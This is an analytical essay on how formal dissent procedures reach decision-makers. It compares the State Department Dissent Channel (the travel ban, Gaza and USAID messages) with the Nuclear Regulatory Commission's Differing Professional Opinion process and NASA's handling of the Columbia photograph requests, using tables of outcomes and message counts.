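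The organizers submitted the message on 31 January. Reuters put the number of signers at about 900 and the New York Times at about 1,000. The department's acting spokesman said its leaders valued and respected the channel. The new Secretary, Rex Tillerson, did not take office until the next day. In his first speech to the staff, on 2 February, he asked them not to let personal convictions get in the way of working as one team.

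A federal judge blocked the order on 3 February. In March Trump issued a narrower version that left out Iraq and exempted people who already had visas. The Supreme Court upheld a third version in June 2018. The March changes met some of the signers' objections, but government lawyers needed an order that could survive in court, and the Pentagon wanted to keep Iraq's cooperation against ISIS. We see no good reason to credit the dissent with the changes. The dissent reached the second stage of reach, delivery, and we know of no public evidence that it got further.

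### Gaza

The war in Gaza began after Hamas, the armed group that governed the territory, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. President Biden backed Israel's military response and at first opposed a ceasefire. By mid-November State Department employees had sent Blinken at least three dissent messages, according to the New York Times. Employees continued to use the channel later in the war, but the department has not published the total number of messages.

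The press obtained parts of two messages. In the one Politico reported on, the writers wanted the United States to support a ceasefire and to criticize Israel's conduct publicly as well as privately. They thought the gap between American officials' private and public statements made the United States look biased and dishonest across the region. Axios reported on the other, a five-page memo whose 100 signers, from the State Department and USAID, accused Israel of war crimes and Biden of spreading misinformation about the war.

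News coverage often mentioned these messages together with open letters from the same weeks, including one from more than 1,000 USAID employees and one from more than 400 officials across the government. The open letters were the largest protests by government staff over Gaza, but they did not go through the Dissent Channel, and most of the signers withheld their names.

Blinken wrote to all department employees on 13 November. He acknowledged that some of them disagreed with the policy, described the meetings he had set up to hear their views, and told them "we're listening". His letter was far friendlier than Spicer's response, but it was addressed to the whole staff and did not answer the dissenters' arguments. If he kept to his practice of answering every dissent, the dissenters also received individual replies, which the department keeps confidential.

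American officials did begin to speak more critically. On 10 November Blinken said that far too many Palestinians had been killed, which was close to what staff had wanted in the first memo. But the reported death toll in Gaza had passed 10,000 by then, and Arab governments were making the same complaint. In an ordinary cable seen by CNN, the embassy in Oman also warned of damage to American standing. The United States vetoed Security Council resolutions calling for a ceasefire in December 2023 and February 2024, and kept supplying most of the weapons Israel wanted. In May 2024 Biden held back one shipment of heavy bombs.

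Annelle Sheline, who resigned from the department's human rights bureau in March 2024, said she had first tried dissent messages and staff meetings. Like the Syria message, the Gaza messages mostly expressed disagreement with a President who knew the main facts. They were probably read (the third stage) and may have been weighed in the decision (the fifth), since Blinken was closely involved in the policy throughout.

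### The message against closing USAID

Trump froze almost all foreign aid on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and gave Elon Musk the job of dismantling USAID. By early March the administration had put thousands of employees and contractors on leave or fired them. It had also decided to end nearly 5,800 of the 6,200 multiyear awards it had reviewed, a cut of $54 billion, according to NDTV's *US Diplomats Join Letter To Marco Rubio To Protest Dismantling Of USAID*.

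*Honoring Excellence and Constructive Dissent* (Parkhomenko, 2026) names ten Foreign Service officers from USAID and the State Department who submitted the dissent. At least two managed contracts and agreements for USAID in Mexico, and another was deputy director of the office that did this work in Ukraine. They knew how the agency paid for things, and they warned in their message that unpaid invoices were straining American contractors and making the government look like an unreliable partner.

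The signers also wrote that cutting aid left openings for rival powers, endangered Americans abroad and had already harmed millions of people. The administration had announced waivers for life-saving programs, but the signers said the money was still not flowing. According to The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable*, they asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to stop dismantling USAID, restore foreign assistance, resume vital programs and halt the layoffs. They also wanted future staffing decisions to comply with federal job protections.

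The demands about jobs came close to the channel's limit on personnel complaints. We think the signers were entitled to include them, because an agency that loses its staff can't deliver aid. Carrie Muntean, a senior officer who won a different dissent award that year, complained that the channel "exists only for policy concerns". She circulated her own paper on leadership at the department outside the channel.

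The Bulwark had the text by Wednesday 5 March, while the organizers were still collecting signatures. Only some signers gave their names, and unnamed signatures are hard for a Secretary to verify. An early Reuters report, carried by Arab News as *Hundreds of US diplomats join letter to Rubio* (2025), said the organizers were expected to file the message, and a later version said they had filed it. Both versions wrongly describe the channel as anonymous.

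A department spokesperson told Reuters, "We do not comment on leaked internal communication." Andrea Capellán, a co-author of the cable, later said that Rubio had publicly denied that it existed. Her account is uncorroborated, but if she is right, the authors had good reason to doubt that anyone had considered their argument.

The dismantling continued without pause before the normal window for a reply to the dissent opened in mid-April. The Foreign Service Journal's *Dismantling of USAID* (2025) reports that employees in the agency's annexes had 15 minutes each to collect their belongings on 12, 13 and 14 March. Rubio said that month that the government had canceled more than 80 percent of USAID programs. On 28 March the administration told staff it would eliminate every job the law did not require (Heavey, Chiacu and colleagues, 2025, *USAID staff told all jobs not required by law to be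 eliminated*).

USAID had terminated about 6,780 of its 7,510 awards by March 2026, according to a Government Accountability Office figure cited in IBTimes UK's *Six Senior State Department Officials Leave* (2026). The State Department took over the selected functions and awards that remained in July 2025.

### Did the message prompt congressional inquiries?

The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' professional association, gave the ten authors its 2025 William R. Rivkin Award, which honors constructive dissent by mid-level officers. The award citation in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits the message with increasing scrutiny inside the government and says it "prompted congressional inquiries". But Eric Burkett, another of the authors, said he was proud of taking a stand "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been".

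Congress was interested in USAID before the dissent. In a letter of 4 February, published by Senator Heinrich's office (2025), senators accused the administration of "brazen and illegal attempts to destroy" the agency. The Democratic senators Shaheen and Schatz complained separately to Rubio that he had not answered their letters or provided the briefings they wanted.

Members of Congress kept asking after the message, but each request had a more immediate cause:

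- In a letter of 2 April, from Representative Pingree's office (2025), House members asked how USAID officers could apply for jobs at the State Department. They were responding to a notice that staff had received on 28 March.
- Democratic senators questioned Rubio about aid cuts on 20 May, in a hearing that also covered Russia and refugees, as Michigan Public's *Rubio defends Trump's foreign policy as Democrats grill him on Putin* (2025) reports.
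- Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, followed up on a briefing of 28 April at which officials had failed to explain the department's reorganization (Meeks (2025)).
- In July Meeks (2025) asked for written answers about the costs of removing USAID's staff, as the State Department took over its programs.

The message may well have helped members prepare their questions, because reporters had published long extracts and its writers knew the agency's contracts. But the citation gives no example of an inquiry that began with the message. We think the evidence supports "contributed to" at most. We would change our view if a member's letter cited the message as the reason for an investigation.

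### How a mass message differs from a memo

According to Reuters, about a dozen dissenting officials wrote to Tillerson on 28 July 2017 after he left Iraq, Myanmar and Afghanistan off an official list of countries that use child soldiers. They argued that he had broken the law that requires the list. Brian Hook, the director of the Policy Planning Staff, replied on 1 September. He conceded that all three countries had used child soldiers, but distinguished governments making sincere efforts to stop from those that were not.

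Hook replied after 25 working days and addressed the argument. Tillerson did not change his decision, but the department put Iraq and Myanmar back on the list in 2018, under his successor, and added Afghanistan in 2019. The dissent may have had some influence, though the facts in those countries also strongly supported listing them.

The table compares that memo with five other messages.

| Message | Signers | When the press learned of it | Response of senior officials |
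|---|---|---|---|
| Child soldiers, 2017 | About 12 | Almost four months after submission | Hook replied in writing |
| Kabul, 2021 | 23 | 37 days after submission | Blinken said he had read it and responded |
| Syria, 2016 | 51 | Almost at once | Kerry praised it and met some signers |
| Gaza, the memo Axios saw, 2023 | 100 | Within weeks | Blinken wrote to all employees |
| USAID, 2025 | More than 700 | Before submission | The department declined to comment |
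| Travel ban, 2017 | About 1,000 | Before submission | Spicer told objectors to accept the policy or leave |

Organizers can't collect hundreds of signatures without showing the text to hundreds of people, any of whom can pass it to a reporter. This may explain why the two largest messages reached the press before they reached the Secretary. But both also protested the first acts of a new President, whose officials many signers already distrusted, and six cases are too few to separate the effect of size from that of the administration in office.

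One officer can report what a travel ban is doing at her embassy, but when a thousand people sign a dissent, leaders have reason to think that many of those who must carry out the policy expect it to do harm. It is also harder for leaders to dismiss the objection as one person's grievance, and they can't easily punish a thousand people without disrupting the department.

But signatures are a poor measure of opinion. Only about 4 percent of the department's Foreign Service and civil service employees signed the travel ban message. The others may have disagreed, feared the consequences or never seen it. Organizers circulate a draft among people likely to sign, and the total doesn't distinguish someone who works on the problem every day from someone who feels strongly about it. The Syria message had fewer signers, but nearly all of them had worked on Syria.

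Organizers also have to write something hundreds of people can accept. This favors general statements about values and national interests over narrow claims like the one in the child soldiers memo, which the director of the Policy Planning Staff could check against a statute.

A President can also treat a mass message as political opposition. *Why Does Trump Hate the State Department?*, a column in The American Conservative, argues that a department that opposes the President will become irrelevant. The USAID signers tried to avoid being seen as opponents by writing that they dissented "not out of opposition to the administration". The channel's history supports them to some extent, since diplomats also used it against Obama over Syria and against Biden over Afghanistan and Gaza. But a President who already believes that the department is hostile will probably see 700 signatures as confirmation.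 We suspect that the USAID signers would have done no better with a quiet memo, because the administration was already so firmly committed. If the Secretary had been undecided, a short message from the ten contracting and policy experts might have been more persuasive than one with 700 names.

### Layoffs, promotions and envoys

In July 2025 the State Department began laying off more than 1,000 civil servants and nearly 250 Foreign Service officers. It completed the Foreign Service dismissals in May 2026 with a short email, according to *As global crises multiply, scores of US diplomats say they have been* (Hansler, 2026). AFSA estimates that about 2,000 Foreign Service officers left during 2025, many of them experienced people who saw no prospect of promotion. The department says it removed duplicate positions and can now respond faster.

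The layoffs eliminated whole offices, and we know of no evidence that the department chose people because they had dissented. But the layoffs still affect dissent, because thousands of people who know the department's work lost access to the channel, and those who remain have seen how quickly they could lose their jobs.

In 2025 the department also added "fidelity" to its criteria for promoting diplomats. Fidelity covers commitment to the government's policies and to the chain of command. Supervisors now rate employees on a numerical scale and give short written answers about their performance. The American Conservative's columnist defends the new evaluations as more data-driven and less clubby, which is a reasonable aim. But an ambassador could now punish a dissenter with a low fidelity score, which would give the dissenter less evidence for a grievance than a written paragraph would.

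On his first day Rubio said he wanted the department to be at the core of how the government formulates foreign policy. Since then much of the most important diplomacy has moved to two presidential envoys, Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner and his old friend Steve Witkoff, a real estate developer. *Trump's diplomatic overhaul pushes allies toward back channels*, a Reuters account published by The Telegraph India, draws on interviews with more than 50 senior diplomats, White House officials and recently retired ambassadors. Reuters found that some foreign governments now give these envoys priority over official channels. After Trump threatened on 7 April 2026 that "a whole civilization will die tonight" in Iran, a European government asked the State Department what he meant, and officials there didn't know.

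A spokesman replied that the President has the right to decide who represents the country. He does, but neither envoy is on the Dissent Channel's distribution list. An officer with evidence against a negotiating position in the Iran or Ukraine talks can send it to the Secretary, who may not be running the negotiation. However, in May 2025 Trump also made Rubio, his Secretary of State, acting national security adviser. A message that persuades Rubio therefore gets closer to the President than one that persuaded Rogers, Kerry or Blinken, although holding both jobs also leaves him less time to read it.

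### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA) surveyed its active-duty members in the late summer of both years. In 2025 more than 2,100 replied, about a third of those it asked (Shinn (2025), in *U.S. Foreign Service at the Breaking Point*). Of these, 98 percent said morale had fallen since January, and 86 percent said the administration's changes had made it harder to carry out foreign policy (Hansler (2025), in *Trump administration changes have left US diplomats demoralized*). *At the Breaking Point*, AFSA's report on the results, warned that speaking truth to power was becoming "an occupational hazard".

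The 2026 survey is more relevant to dissent. CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* (2026) reports that AFSA sent it to 6,400 members between 19 August and 19 September and received 1,061 replies. Asked for the most urgent issues facing the Foreign Service, 74 percent put political interference in diplomacy among the top three. The Straits Times' *US diplomats warn Trump's policies straining ties with allies* reports that some respondents said their dispatches had to reflect Washington's political views, which limited their ability to send unwelcome news. This resembles what Lars Hydle described in Saigon in 1967. Neither article gives the number of respondents who reported it.

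Fear of monitoring could deter dissenters even more directly. HeadTopics' *AFSA*, a Spanish-language account of the survey, says 71 percent of respondents worried that someone might be monitoring their activities or communications. We give this figure less weight than the others because it comes from a secondhand account, and worry about monitoring doesn't prove that it is happening. But the channel requires officers to give their names, which won't do much to reassure those who have this worry.

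Only 17 percent of members answered the 2026 survey, half the rate of the year before. The 74 percent who ranked political interference so high are about 785 people, or 12 percent of those AFSA invited. Unhappy members may have been more likely to reply and frightened members less likely, so the survey could exaggerate the problem or understate it. It also missed diplomats who had already left and those who don't belong to AFSA.

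Without its bargaining rights, AFSA could not push back against the department's job cuts, Kelemen (2025) reports in *Survey finds low morale among U.S. diplomats after sweeping job cuts*. AFSA's president, John Dinkelman, was among the officers laid off. He has said that diplomats around the world are reluctant to offer candid assessments, but would not say how many the department had reassigned for doing so, because he feared further retaliation against them.

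The department rejected the 2026 findings. Its press adviser, Juliana Camacho, called the survey "skewed" and attributed it to "disgruntled employees who apparently have a lot of time on their hands". She was right that the respondents selected themselves, but calling them disgruntled doesn't address what they said about pressure on their reporting, and is unlikely to encourage anyone to come forward. A separate survey of 11,083 federal employees gives some support to AFSA's picture of morale. The Foreign Service Journal's *Survey Finds Federal Workforce Demoralized* (2026) reports a government-wide score of 32 out of 100 for engagement and satisfaction, though this is only weak evidence about dissent at the State Department.

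We think the surveys are good evidence that hundreds of serving diplomats see political pressure on their work as a serious problem. We can't tell from the surveys what share of the whole service agrees, or how many officers have decided against writing a dissent message.

### The channel during the Iran war

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 is the kind of crisis the department built the channel for. The department's Bureau of Near Eastern Affairs had lost more than 80 staff, and the administration had merged the Iran and Iraq offices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Department has cut jobs with deep expertise in Middle East* (2026). Current and former officials told reporters that the remaining staff felt nobody listened to their analysis or advice. The department strongly disputed this account and said the reporters' sources had no direct knowledge of its crisis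 work.

No dissent message about the war appears to have become public. This could mean that nobody has written one, or that any message has stayed confidential, as happened for five weeks in the summer of 2021. The messages of 2017 and 2025 may make dissents seem to become public faster than they usually do, because most small ones never do.

Embassies still sent some unwelcome information through ordinary channels. In a cable circulated in March, the embassy in Jerusalem reported that Israeli officials privately expected Iranian protesters to "get slaughtered" if they rose against their government, even as Israel publicly called for an uprising. The embassy also relayed an Israeli assessment that the Iranian regime was "not cracking". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried the story from the Washington Post, which had seen the cable. The cable is evidence that embassies had not stopped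 sending bad news altogether, though one example can't refute the survey responses about pressure on reporting.

We know of no formal decision to restrict the channel. But it has lost the USAID officers who accounted for many of the signers in 2025, and the department's remaining employees have less job security. People outside the department also make some of the decisions these employees might want to influence.

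*New Report Finds Policy Dissent Channels for Federal Workers Fall Short*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes the channels at the State Department and other agencies as underused and weakly protected. POGO recommends that agencies accept anonymous dissents, let dissenters appeal when an office rejects a message, and publish figures on use and reported retaliation. It based many of its recommendations on practices at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Anonymity would help an officer who fears monitoring, but it would make it harder for the Secretary to judge the officer's expertise or ask questions. Published figures would show whether employees had stopped using the channel, which nobody outside the department can now determine.

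## Protected dissent at the nuclear regulator and at NASA

Engineers can sometimes settle a dispute with a calculation, a test or a photograph, whereas diplomats who disagree about whether sanctions will fail can't prove in advance who is right. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors in the United States, has experts examine a formal dissent and often publishes the result. In January 2003, NASA engineers wanted photographs that might have shown whether the space shuttle Columbia could land safely, but managers never obtained them.

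### The Differing Professional Opinion procedure

NRC employees and contractors can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) against a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has already adopted. A separate "non-concurrence" procedure covers documents still in draft. The directive that the NRC (2023) approved that July lays out the DPO procedure roughly as follows:

1. The employee normally discusses the disagreement informally first. She then files a form describing the agency's position, her own view, the likely consequences of ignoring it and some alternatives. She can also suggest experts to review it.
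2. A program manager screens the filing within 10 working days and may spend another 10 trying to broker an agreement.
3. The agency sets up a panel, normally of three experts, including one from the employee's list if she supplied one. The chair usually comes from another office. As far as possible, nobody on the panel should have helped to form the disputed position.
4. The panel agrees on a written summary of the issues with the employee, investigates, and reports within 75 working days.
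5. The head of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, decides within another 30 working days and explains the decision in writing.
6. An employee who is dissatisfied has 15 working days to appeal to the Executive Director for Operations, the agency's top staff official. If her office reports directly to the commissioners, they hear the appeal instead. Contractors can't appeal.
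7. Once the case closes, the employee can ask the agency to publish the file, with or without her name. Officials decide what to release.

The fourth step lets the author correct the panel's summary before anyone judges her argument. This protects her against the kind of misrepresentation Thomas Boyatt complained of over his Cyprus memo.

The fifth step is the weakest because the panel's conclusions don't bind the office head, who may have approved the disputed document. One argument for this arrangement is that the office head answers for the office's work and can order changes to it. But the office head is not independent, as the panel is, and the dissenter has to appeal to take the case beyond that office.

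The NRC also has a rule that would be useful at the State Department. When an office sends the commissioners a document associated with a DPO, it has to attach the case file, so the commissioners receive the dissent along with the recommendation it criticizes. No such rule requires a Secretary of State to attach a dissent message to advice for the President.

An employee who wants confidentiality can ask a manager or the program manager to file for her. That person knows who she is and passes messages between her and the panel. The NRC does not accept a DPO from someone whose identity is entirely unknown, so it does not offer the anonymous dissent that the Project On Government Oversight recommends.

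### Two reactor disputes

On 6 October 2008 an NRC employee filed a challenge to the way staff were closing a long-running safety issue, according to a list of documents that the NRC released. If a pipe broke inside certain reactors, loose debris could clog the screens through which emergency pumps draw cooling water. Eric Leeds, the director of the office that regulates reactors, chose the reviewers and decided the case, although his own staff were running the process under challenge. He appointed three panel members on 4 November (Leeds (2008), in *Ad Hoc Review Panel*). The panel reported on 19 March 2009, and Leeds issued his decision on 27 May, nearly eight months after the filing. The case was on appeal by July, according to the NRC documents.

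In July 2013, Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a DPO. The plant's owner had found that nearby faults could shake the site harder than one of the earthquakes used in the plant's design. Peck argued that the owner had not shown that important equipment still met the terms of the license, and that the reactors should not run until it had.

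NRC officials replied that engineers had already evaluated the plant for a stronger earthquake on another fault, the Hosgri, and that the new estimates fell within that evaluation. Peck thought the Hosgri evaluation used less cautious assumptions and could not substitute for the analysis the license required. The reactors kept running throughout the dispute. The panel found no significant safety concern. The head of the reactor office rejected the DPO in May 2014, and the Executive Director for Operations rejected Peck's appeal that September.

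The filing leaked to the press in August, and the NRC published the case file after the appeal. Peck's dissent reached the fifth stage, in which a dissent is weighed in the decision. Outsiders can check this by reading both sides, which is seldom possible with a dissent message. Seismic expertise alone could not settle the dispute, because the two sides differed less over how hard the ground might shake than over which analysis the license required.

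### How often employees use it, and what they fear

Employees filed 28 DPOs between 2004 and November 2014, or two to three a year, according to the NRC (2014). One employee withdrew a filing, and the NRC decided 24 of the others. The agency does not appear to publish a success rate.

A success rate would be difficult to calculate because an employee's dissent can lead to improvements without getting the agency to reverse its decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* describes a case in which an employee objected to the way staff had split the approval of a license request into two steps. The panel recommended further guidance if such splits became more common, and noted that staff could have explained the first approval more clearly.

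Fear of reprisal has persisted through several revisions of the procedure. *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, a 2000 audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, noted that reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 had all found this fear. Two years later a review panel recommended an appeal process, an agency-wide program manager and steps to reduce the fear (NRC, 2002). The NRC adopted the first two. In 2014 the agency was encouraged that only 15 percent of employees said they would be unwilling to file a differing professional opinion, although this meant several hundred people.

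In the NRC's 2015 staff survey, only 68 percent of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 64 percent thought people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. One in five had heard of someone who experienced a negative reaction within the past year after raising a differing view. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the NRC, reported these agency figures in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. The group's *Chillin' at the NRC* cites other NRC survey results, in which nearly a fifth of the workforce expected the DPO program to harm the careers of those who used it.

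These surveys measure fear of reprisals better than reprisals themselves, because many people can hear about the same incident and an employee who misses a promotion may be wrong about the reason. Still, Utility Dive reported that employees quoted in a leaked copy of the NRC's study said they had lost promotions after using the dissent programs. The NRC's rules forbid such retaliation, as the State Department's do, but a dissenter would find it just as hard to prove at the NRC as at the State Department.

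### Faster reviews since March 2026

The NRC announced a faster procedure on 6 March 2026. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency now aims to finish a DPO in 11 to 21 working days, down from 135, and a non-concurrence in 11 to 15, down from 59. Staff first rank each issue by safety significance and check whether the agency has already dealt with it. Reviewers then work on the dissent full time, instead of fitting it around their normal duties.

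Congress had asked for something like this in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which directed the NRC to keep the effect of a dissent on decisions and schedules proportionate to its importance for safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports advanced reactors, made a similar argument in its *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025). The NRC was also under pressure to speed up its other work. A presidential order of May 2025 set an 18-month limit on licensing decisions for new reactors, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026).

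Mike King, the Executive Director for Operations, told Nuclear News that the old reviews were slow and that "many of these issues are not all that safety significant". He has a point about delay, because an answer that takes most of a year may come too late to help. The full-time reviewers are probably the best part of the change. But the NRC had tested the new procedure on only two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 working days. Employees use the two procedures a combined ten or so times a year at most, so a fair test on difficult DPOs will take a while. A panel that once had 75 working days to investigate a complex seismic question could hardly do the same work in 21.

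The ranking also creates a new filter. Many dissenters argue that the agency has underestimated a danger, so a reviewer who starts from the agency's view may rank the issue too low and give it too little attention. The risk depends largely on who does the ranking and how easily the employee can challenge it.

The people needed for these reviews are also leaving. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior experts, and hired only 59. The White House has also proposed a 24.2 percent cut to the budget of the Inspector General, who investigates alleged reprisals.

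### The photographs of Columbia

Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. Less than two minutes later a large piece of foam insulation broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers reviewing the launch film noticed the strike at 9:30 the next morning, according to Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*, which reproduces the accident board's account. They worried about its force, but none of the 12 ground camera sites had a clear view of the impact. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on six earlier flights, but nobody had seen such a large strike so late in the ascent (NASA (2013)).

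Military satellites or telescopes might have photographed the wing in orbit. Engineers tried to get such pictures in three ways:

- Bob Page, who chaired the group studying the launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager in Florida, to explore the possibility.
- A manager at a NASA contractor asked the shuttle program's head of systems integration in Houston what it would take to get the pictures.
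- Rodney Rocha, a structural engineer who helped to lead the team assessing the damage, emailed his own engineering managers.

Hale and the Houston official each contacted the Defense Department, which started to respond. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard that someone wanted pictures and spent much of 22 January asking who it was. She told reporters she had learned nothing. The New York Times (2003) noted that Rocha worked in the Mission Evaluation Room, one of the places she had asked. NASA then withdrew the request. CBS News reported that a NASA official also rejected a separate offer of help from an Air Force surveillance agency.

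When Rocha learned that NASA would not pursue the pictures, he drafted an email calling the decision wrong and close to irresponsible. He never sent it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. He also kept quiet at a meeting that Ham led, and later said he regretted his silence. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003) reports that Ham said after the accident that she had never received a formal request. Her account is compatible with the engineers' belief that they had asked, because they had used informal contacts and the engineering department's hierarchy, while she was looking for a requirement from the people running the flight. In terms of the stages of reach, the engineers sent their request but did not deliver it to her in a form she recognized. A labeled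 message with a fixed list of recipients, like a dissent cable, would probably have solved that part of the problem.

Delivering the engineers' concerns might not have been enough, because Ham and other managers already thought of foam damage as something to repair between flights, not as a danger to the crew. A senior NASA official later testified that the agency could have had the pictures if it had declared the matter urgent, but "we had no basis upon which to determine urgency" (SpaceRef). The engineers wanted the pictures to find out how urgent the matter was, but managers asked them to show a need first, which required evidence that only the pictures could supply. The NRC could repeat this mistake if it ranks dissents by importance before anyone has investigated them.

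Hal Gehman, the chairman of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, told Congress that nobody knew whether pictures would have saved the crew, according to the journalist Tim Furniss. The board later concluded that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognized the damage early enough. It also found that the information available during the flight was adequate to determine the effect of the strike, even without better images (Spaceflight Now). NASA's failure was therefore partly in how it analyzed the evidence it already had.

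### What the board recommended

NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The board found that this was not true in practice, and that safety staff had often accepted serious risks without adequate analysis (*The Accident's Organizational Causes*, 2003). The engineers had a formal right to speak up but no practical way to make managers address their concerns.

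The board's one recommendation that dealt directly with the lost photographs was to make pictures of every shuttle in orbit a standard requirement, so that no engineer would need to argue for them again. This was probably better than a stronger right to ask, because it took the decision away from managers who were under pressure to keep to a schedule.

The board also wanted an independent engineering authority to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA eventually divided this role among "technical authorities" for engineering, safety and health, whose funding does not come from the programs they oversee.

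### NASA's formal dissent procedure

NASA's current dissent procedure is part of its rules for managing space flight programs, which it revised in 2021. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while still disagreeing, or file a formal dissent. A formal dissent must concern something important enough for higher management to review promptly and have a sound technical or other rationale.

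The two sides then write a joint document listing the facts they agree on, their different positions and their recommendations. It goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is also told of the dispute. In an emergency, the two sides can present the dispute orally and write it down afterwards. Management gives its decision to the dissenter and adds it to the project's records. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can keep appealing, up to the NASA Administrator.

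Rocha could have used such a procedure in 2003. Ham would have known who wanted the pictures and why, and her superior would have known about the disagreement. Rocha would still have needed the courage to file, and the managers he was criticizing would have had to cooperate on a joint document.

NASA officials used some of the new arrangements in June 2006, when the agency was deciding whether to launch the shuttle Discovery. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed the launch on the record because more foam might break off the tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, approved it anyway. Scolese and O'Connor did not take the matter further, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since even a risky launch will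 usually succeed. But he knew who disagreed and why, as the process was meant to ensure.

NASA does not appear to publish counts of formal dissents or regular audits of its dissent procedure, so it is hard to tell how well the procedure works for junior engineers. In July 2025 nearly 300 current and former employees addressed an open letter, the Voyager Declaration, to the acting Administrator, Sean Duffy. They objected to budget and staff cuts and warned that weakening the technical authorities would abandon the lessons of the Columbia accident. Many signed anonymously. The letter suggests that some employees did not trust NASA's internal procedures to protect them, though it is weak evidence of how many fear reprisal.

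### Comparison with the Dissent Channel

| | Dissent Channel | NRC | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the dissent | The Policy Planning Staff writes the reply; the Secretary can act on the message | An expert panel advises and a senior official decides | Successively higher levels of management |
| Independence from the original decision | Separate from the regional bureaus, but works for the Secretary | The panel largely is; the first decision-maker often isn't | Technical authorities have separate funding; program managers remain involved |
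| Published reasons | No | Often, if the author asks and officials agree | Not routinely; they go to the dissenter and into the project's records |
| Can work stop meanwhile? | No automatic pause | No automatic pause, but officials can act at once on an urgent safety concern | The project can usually continue at its own risk after informing higher management |

The NRC gives a dissenter the most thorough hearing of the three agencies. A panel of colleagues has to investigate her claim and explain its findings, which makes it harder for the deciding official to dismiss her by restating policy. The process depends on experts who can judge the claim and did not help make the decision. Such experts are easier to find for a technical question about pumps than for a political one, such as whether Assad would negotiate.

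None of the agencies lets a dissenter stop work just by filing a dissent. That is defensible, because the NRC makes thousands of decisions a year and one employee could otherwise hold up any of them. A pause also helps only when waiting is safe. NASA could have postponed Discovery's launch, but Columbia was already in orbit with limited supplies, and engineers needed a photograph of it within days.

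## What the cases show together about reaching decision-makers

For each dissent described so far, the table lists the last stage that documents or testimony confirm it reached. The last four rows come from NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Columbia requests were informal.

| Dissent | Last confirmed stage | May also have reached | Did policy move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Pakistan, 1971 | Answered | Weighed | No |
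| Cyprus memo, 1974 | Delivered | Read | No; the coup and the first invasion had already happened |
| Reporting from Vietnam, 1974 | Answered | – | No known change |
| Bosnia, 1992 | Sent | Unknown | In 1995, mainly because of Srebrenica and the course of the war |
| Syria, 2016 | Read | Answered | No |
| Travel ban, 2017 | Delivered | Unknown | Partly, but for legal and military reasons |
| Child soldiers, 2017 | Answered | Weighed | Not at first; the department listed the three countries in 2018 and 2019 |
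| Kabul, 2021 | Answered | Weighed, by Blinken's account | The flights were already planned; some contingency work was new |
| Gaza, 2023 | Sent | Read | No major change |
| USAID, 2025 | Sent | Unknown | No |
| Columbia photographs, 2003 | Sent | – | No |
| Discovery launch, 2006 | Weighed | – | No; the shuttle flew |
| Reactor pump screens, 2008 | Weighed | – | Unknown |
| Diablo Canyon, 2013 | Weighed | – | No; the reactors kept running |

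Four of the ten Dissent Channel messages got a confirmed answer, and none clearly changed a major decision. The three formal dissents at the technical agencies got further, because officials there had to address the argument before deciding. In the two cases with a known outcome, the officials went ahead anyway.

### How many messages there have been

Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files, almost nine a year from 1972 to 2017. The department had about 25,000 Foreign Service and civil service employees in 2017, so the average was roughly one message a year for every 2,800 people who could have sent one.

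Many accounts give a much lower total of 123 messages for the channel's first four decades. That number matches the one Bird published in November 1984, when the channel was 13 years old. Later writers seem to have repeated it and applied it to the wrong period. The Foreign Service Journal gives figures of 200 messages by 1991 and another 106 between 1994 and 2010, so 123 cannot be the total for four decades.

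| Period | Messages | Average per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 to November 1984 | 123 | 9 to 10 | Bird |
| Carter administration | 75 | 19 | The Foreign Service Journal |
| Reagan and first Bush administrations | 84 | 7 | The Foreign Service Journal |
| 1994 to 2010 | 106 | 6 | The Foreign Service Journal |
| 1972 to 2017 | 404 | Almost 9 | Berndt and Holzer |

The counts are not fully consistent. If 306 messages belong to the years that the Journal covers, about 98 are left for 1992, 1993 and the seven years from 2011 to 2017, or 11 a year. That is nearly twice the average for 1994 to 2010. Use may have risen, since the Journal lists 14 messages for 2010 alone, but earlier counts may also have missed some. For 1977, the busiest year, Bird gives 28 messages, the Journal 30 and Berndt and Holzer 33. Kashkett (2005), in *On Dissent and Disloyalty*, gives 32. Berndt and Holzer's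 figure is probably the best because they used the retired files.

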